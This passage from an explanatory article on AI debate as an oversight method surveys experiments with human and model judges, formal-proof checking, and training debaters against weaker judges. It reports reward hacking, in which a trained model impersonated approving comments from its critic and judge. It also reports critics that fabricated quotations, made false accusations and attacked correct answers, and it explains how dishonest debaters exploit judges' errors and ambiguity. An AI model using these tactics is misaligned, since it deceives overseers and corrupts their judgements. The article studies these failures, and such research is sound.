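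They agree that the results don't refute the protocol. The debates were too shallow for serious obfuscation, and Guan and Hou didn't plant hidden flaws or measure whether provers used them. In the experiment, small models couldn't learn to divide a claim sensibly or estimate the pieces. They would have to do both before anyone could test the answer to obfuscation. The passages were also in ordinary language, so the results provide little evidence about technical concepts.

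### Where ambiguity goes in formal mathematics

Some technical subjects make ambiguity easier to control. Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, based on mathematical proofs about formal versions of debate rather than experiments. Partly because of this confidence, they chose physics questions that needed little formal mathematics.

In a formal language such as Lean, where a computer can check definitions and proofs, every symbol has a fixed definition. If a debater defines displacement as the volume of submerged ice plus the volume of submerged air, the symbol for displacement means that in every line, and the computer rejects any step that depends on a different quantity. An equivocal argument like the one in the iceberg debate can't pass, because the debater has to choose one reading before the proof begins.

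Terms with fixed meanings don't prevent obfuscation on their own, as the four-leaf argument shows. Formal proofs avoid it because a computer checks every line. The dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example would have to supply complete proofs of both claims, and no valid proof exists for the false one. But requiring a formal proof gives up the advantage of recursion, because somebody has to write out the whole proof.

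The remaining ambiguity is in the translation between the ordinary question and the formal statement. The earlier example, "An input crashes every version of the program", has a weaker reading in which each version may crash on a different input. A dishonest debater could formalise that reading, prove it with every line valid, and then present the result in English as if one input crashed every version.

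Mistakes in translation can also be accidental. In Lean, the statement "*a* − *b* + *b* = *a*" is false for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), even though subtracting a number and then adding it back normally changes nothing. Because there are no negative natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so it calculates 3 − 5 + 5 as 5 instead of 3. A translator who forgets this convention will write a different claim from the one intended.

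A formal statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because there are no such primes. If a translator accidentally adds conditions that nothing can satisfy, a proof checker will accept a proof of almost any conclusion from them. The checker can't detect the mistake because it isn't given the original sentence. Somebody who understands both versions has to compare them to find out how often translations go wrong.

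A non-expert judge usually can't read the formal version, so the debaters would have to explain it in ordinary language, which can reintroduce ambiguity. But this dispute is easier than the one about the iceberg, because the honest debater can give a test case. To expose the mistake about subtraction, it can ask what the formal expression gives when *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. A computer calculates the answer, so the opponent can't reinterpret it. The judge then only has to decide whether 5 is what the original question meant.

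Software allows similar tests. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a dispute over a large change to a program. The debaters narrow it to one function, then to one call to a library, and finally to which version of the library the live system uses. A human can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. It is harder to settle whether the program does what its users wanted, because they probably described that in ordinary language.

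## Debates between language models: which judges benefit and what trained debaters exploit

Carro and colleagues showed debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to people and to less capable language models. The people became more accurate, but most of the models did not. Other experiments from 2026 use only model judges. Some also train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, so the debaters can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

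### People and models judging the same debates

The debates covered ten little-known developments, such as exascale computing and "mirror life" (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). The team wrote ten questions on each topic, each with one true and one false statement. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from 92 people who each read one debate, and the consultancy result comes from another 80.

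After reading a debate, 19 of the 92 people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 of the 80 switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it. Yet average confidence rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, than after debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

The judges ended with 53 correct answers out of 92, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

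Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a general position on the topic, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up with the same position, worded differently. The rule also left debaters much less room to equivocate.

One question is about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that the government funded exploratory research but changed its priorities after concluding that supersonic commercial flight was not viable. The debater defending the false statement also had to argue that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Its opponent could rebut this simply by mentioning Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976.

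Without the rule, the dishonest debater could have made a better case. The US government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped paying for it in 1971. The supposedly false statement is false if "not viable" means "technically impossible", but close to true if it means "not worth the money". A debater free to choose between these meanings could have switched to the milder one as soon as the opponent brought up Concorde.

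The rule fixed the dishonest debater's position before the debate began. Normally, an honest debater would have to pin that position down by asking questions. The results are therefore evidence about how judges perform when the dishonest debater sticks to one position. The experiment did not vary or measure ambiguity, and no experts checked the statements for second readings or anything else.

The debates gave model judges less new information, probably because many of the facts were already in their training data. The table shows their accuracy when the team assigned them no beliefs about the topic.

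| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, did no better than guessing after the debates.

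To leave more room for improvement, the team also told models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move slightly further towards the belief it was given. The team had instructed the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so it is hard to tell whether a model that kept its false belief had judged the debate badly or had just followed the first instruction.

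Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, equivocation may be hard to detect even for a knowledgeable judge, who may already know every fact in dispute but still have to notice that two sentences use a word in different senses.

### How good the judge has to be

Elasky and colleagues found no level of judge ability at which debate started to help. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

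They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising incorrect ones. The last column shows how many points debate added to this score.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 |
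| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight but benefited a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its programming problems and hardly benefited. The puzzles are much harder than the programming problems, so the solve rates aren't comparable. Among the three judges of code, only the best one benefited. A minimum solve rate between 59% and 65% would fit those three results, but so would many other explanations. The best judge's gain also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

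Two other conditions better predicted whether the judge benefited. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic had no clear advantage. Those judges also checked solutions much less often once a critic was present, and summarised the critic's disagreement instead of checking whether it was right. Since neither condition was met in those two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

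When debate helped, judges mainly accepted fewer wrong solutions. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. This makes sense for code, because a critic can name an input on which the program fails, and no reply will make the program work. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater brings in the second meaning only when it replies to an objection, so a single critique might come too early to expose it. Elasky and colleagues did not vary or measure ambiguity, and their tasks leave little room for it, because a program either passes its tests or fails and a puzzle solution must match the correct grid exactly.

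### Training against a judge

The models in these experiments didn't learn from the verdicts. When a debater is trained on verdicts, any habit that wins becomes more common, even if it wins by exploiting the judge's errors. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

In a training experiment at Google DeepMind, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic reduces the problem. One model, called Alice, solved mathematics problems like those in high-school competitions. Another copy of the model, called Bob, criticised Alice's solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes for "correct", and Bob received the rest. The judge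 never saw the official answers, which the team used only for measurement.

For comparison, Alice was also trained without Bob. Her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. One published example shows how she got away with a wrong answer. In the problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile during the day, in numerical order, and the secretary always types the one on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

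Alice answered 128, which is the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are still in the pile. She had assumed that letter 9 arrives right after letter 8 and comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities instead of one:

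7C0 × 2 + 7C1 × 3 + 7C2 × 4 + … + 7C7 × 9 = 704

Here 7C*k* is the number of ways to choose *k* letters from seven. Alice's solution then included invented approving comments from Bob and the judge, and the real judge ruled that she was correct. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonation.

With Bob, Alice stopped doing this. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the team rewarded her directly for matching the official answers. The two-point gain from adding Bob is small. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that her accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without official answers can't tell when to stop training.

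Bob didn't become honest. In most runs, his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he could earn more reward by attacking them and learned to do so. He often used bold type and emphatic language. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote at great length and won on almost every problem, whether Alice was right or wrong.

The team can tolerate some of this because it discards Bob's text after training and keeps only Alice's first answer. In their commentary on the results, the DeepMind researchers compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who should argue as strongly as possible whatever the truth, but they still list his tricks as a limitation.

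Another test used a weaker version of the judge, which could not reason before answering and had to write fewer than 50 words. Bob then routinely made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. A reply brought no benefit with the normal judge. Software that verifies quotations, as in the debates about stories, might have blocked the invented ones more efficiently than a reply.

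### When "correct" has two meanings

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment from July 2026 on easier mathematics problems. In that experiment, too, a model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged. The proposer's answers improved during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh terms. In the version that allowed replies, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

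Answers can improve even as the judge gets worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, points out that training only needs correct answers to earn more reward on average than incorrect ones. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, it is wrong about most correct solutions, but a proposer is still more likely to have a correct solution accepted than an incorrect one.

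An unclear standard may have helped the critic in the July experiment. This is one reading of the evidence, since nobody tested it. The critic often complained that a solution was incomplete or fell short of a full proof. That can be true of a solution with the right answer, because people solving competition problems usually skip steps. The complaint then works like the argument about the iceberg:

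1. The solution is inadequate.
2. The judge should reject an inadequate solution.
3. Therefore, the judge should reject this one.

If "inadequate" means "missing some steps", the first claim is often true, but the second doesn't follow when the judge is supposed to assess the answer. If it means "giving the wrong answer", the second claim holds, but the first is false for a correct solution. The researchers were unsure whether they had defined the judge's options well and thought that changing them might reduce the problem.

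However, the critic also spoke last and used emphatic language, and either of these, rather than ambiguity, could explain its success. Carro and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

Google DeepMind gave its judge a clearer standard, instructing it that Alice wins if her original final answer is correct and Bob wins if it isn't. Bob still came to dominate when he could write as much as he liked, so a clear standard isn't enough to stop debaters from exploiting the judge.

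Even these instructions contained a second standard, which required the judge to count Alice's solution as incorrect if she relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. The judge could decide which theorems were advanced. Alice's instructions told her that both her reasoning and her answer were critical. Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and Kenton and colleagues report that the judge found this convincing. Under the main rule, a skipped step should matter only if it leads to a wrong answer. The judge may therefore have shifted from judging answers to judging proofs, though the team didn't test this either.

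The DeepMind experiment also provides the closest thing to direct evidence about ambiguity in a trained debate. Bob learned to object to unclear wording in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. An equation such as *x*⁴ = 1 has two real solutions but four complex ones, so a critic could object to either count. The tactic occasionally won Bob some of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

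This is mildly encouraging, but the team gives no counts and did not vary how ambiguous the problems were. The judge could also read the problem, and mathematicians have conventions about which numbers to expect. It would have had less evidence of the intended meaning if Alice had introduced the unclear term herself. Bob's reward was his share of the votes, so he gained something from winning one vote in eight. If his other criticisms of the same solution won no votes, training would favour the quibble.

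### Adding rounds without training

Training takes a lot of compute, so Arcadia Alignment used a substitute that takes less, called best-of-*N*. A model writes many answers, and the researchers check which ones the judge would reward most. If those answers are less accurate than average, training against that judge would probably make the model worse.

The 28 questions came from programming contests, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a much weaker model.

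Without a critic, choosing the answers the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding a critique offset the judge's errors on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. A reply from the proposer helped further on the programming problems and the puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think worked less well than debate on the programming problems and the puzzles, but better on the proofs.

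Arcadia Alignment also selected the critiques that hurt the proposer most, to imitate a critic trained to win. This made no clear difference to accuracy compared with ordinary critiques, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The result seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn did about as badly as training without a critic, or worse. But the two teams used different tasks, and best-of-*N* can only find behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, while a trained proposer may discover new ways to fool a fixed critic.

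One published critique shows how a judge can reach the right verdict through a wrong argument. The problem was about a random walk on a network with a centre and several arms, and the proposed program used a made-up formula. For a network with two arms of length one, the formula gave an average of six moves to visit both ends. A weaker critique also got six, so it found no error in this case. A stronger one got four and called the formula wrong, and the judge then gave the program no chance of being correct.

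The correct average is five. The first move reaches one end, and each attempt to reach the other takes two moves and succeeds half the time, adding four moves on average. The program was therefore wrong, but the calculation that convinced the judge was also wrong. Arcadia Alignment counts this critique as a successful counterexample. A judge who accepts a false calculation for the right verdict might also accept one for the wrong verdict.

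The instructions to these judges left little room for ambiguity. A program had to pass all the hidden tests, a puzzle solution had to match every cell, and a proof had to pass Lean's checks. The team neither varied nor measured ambiguity, so although a reply helped on the programming problems, it may not help in disputes about what someone meant.

### Several judges instead of one

A dishonest debater can exploit a judge's systematic mistakes more easily than random ones, by learning which claims the judge gets wrong and steering the dispute towards them. A judge who is right about 99% of claims might still reach the wrong verdict if the debater can usually steer the dispute to the remaining 1%. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, and proposed diverse juries as a possible defence.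 In 2025, Irving had suggested using several judges.

A jury helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they all misunderstand the same claims, for example by taking "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

After the experiments were over, Carro and colleagues tested juries. They formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes.

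| Method | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The weighted vote was the most accurate method for human judges in the study, but voting makes the effect of debate look larger than it was for individuals. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Voting therefore lowers accuracy when *p* is below 50% and raises it when *p* is above 50%. The people in these groups improved by 13 points on average. An individual improvement of that size from 45% to 58%, for example, becomes a group improvement from 43% to 62%. Weighting the votes by confidence changed the final result for only two groups on net.

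When some participants discussed the debate for three to ten minutes after reading it, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Discussion might have helped more if jurors had disagreed about what a phrase meant, since one could have pointed out a reading the others had missed. The study didn't record whether this happened, and it didn't vary or measure ambiguity in the jury experiments.

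Juries of language models did worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The judge in the minority usually gave way, even when it was right. In discussions without forced consensus, a lone judge with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. A copy that noticed a change of meaning could therefore give in to two copies that hadn't.

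Mixed juries of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate, while juries of seven copies of one model didn't improve. The judges in mixed juries also had different assigned personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the models or the backgrounds caused the improvement. Using seven judges instead of three didn't reliably help.

The debaters in all these jury experiments argued for assigned statements and had not trained against the jury, so they had no chance to learn which errors the jurors shared.
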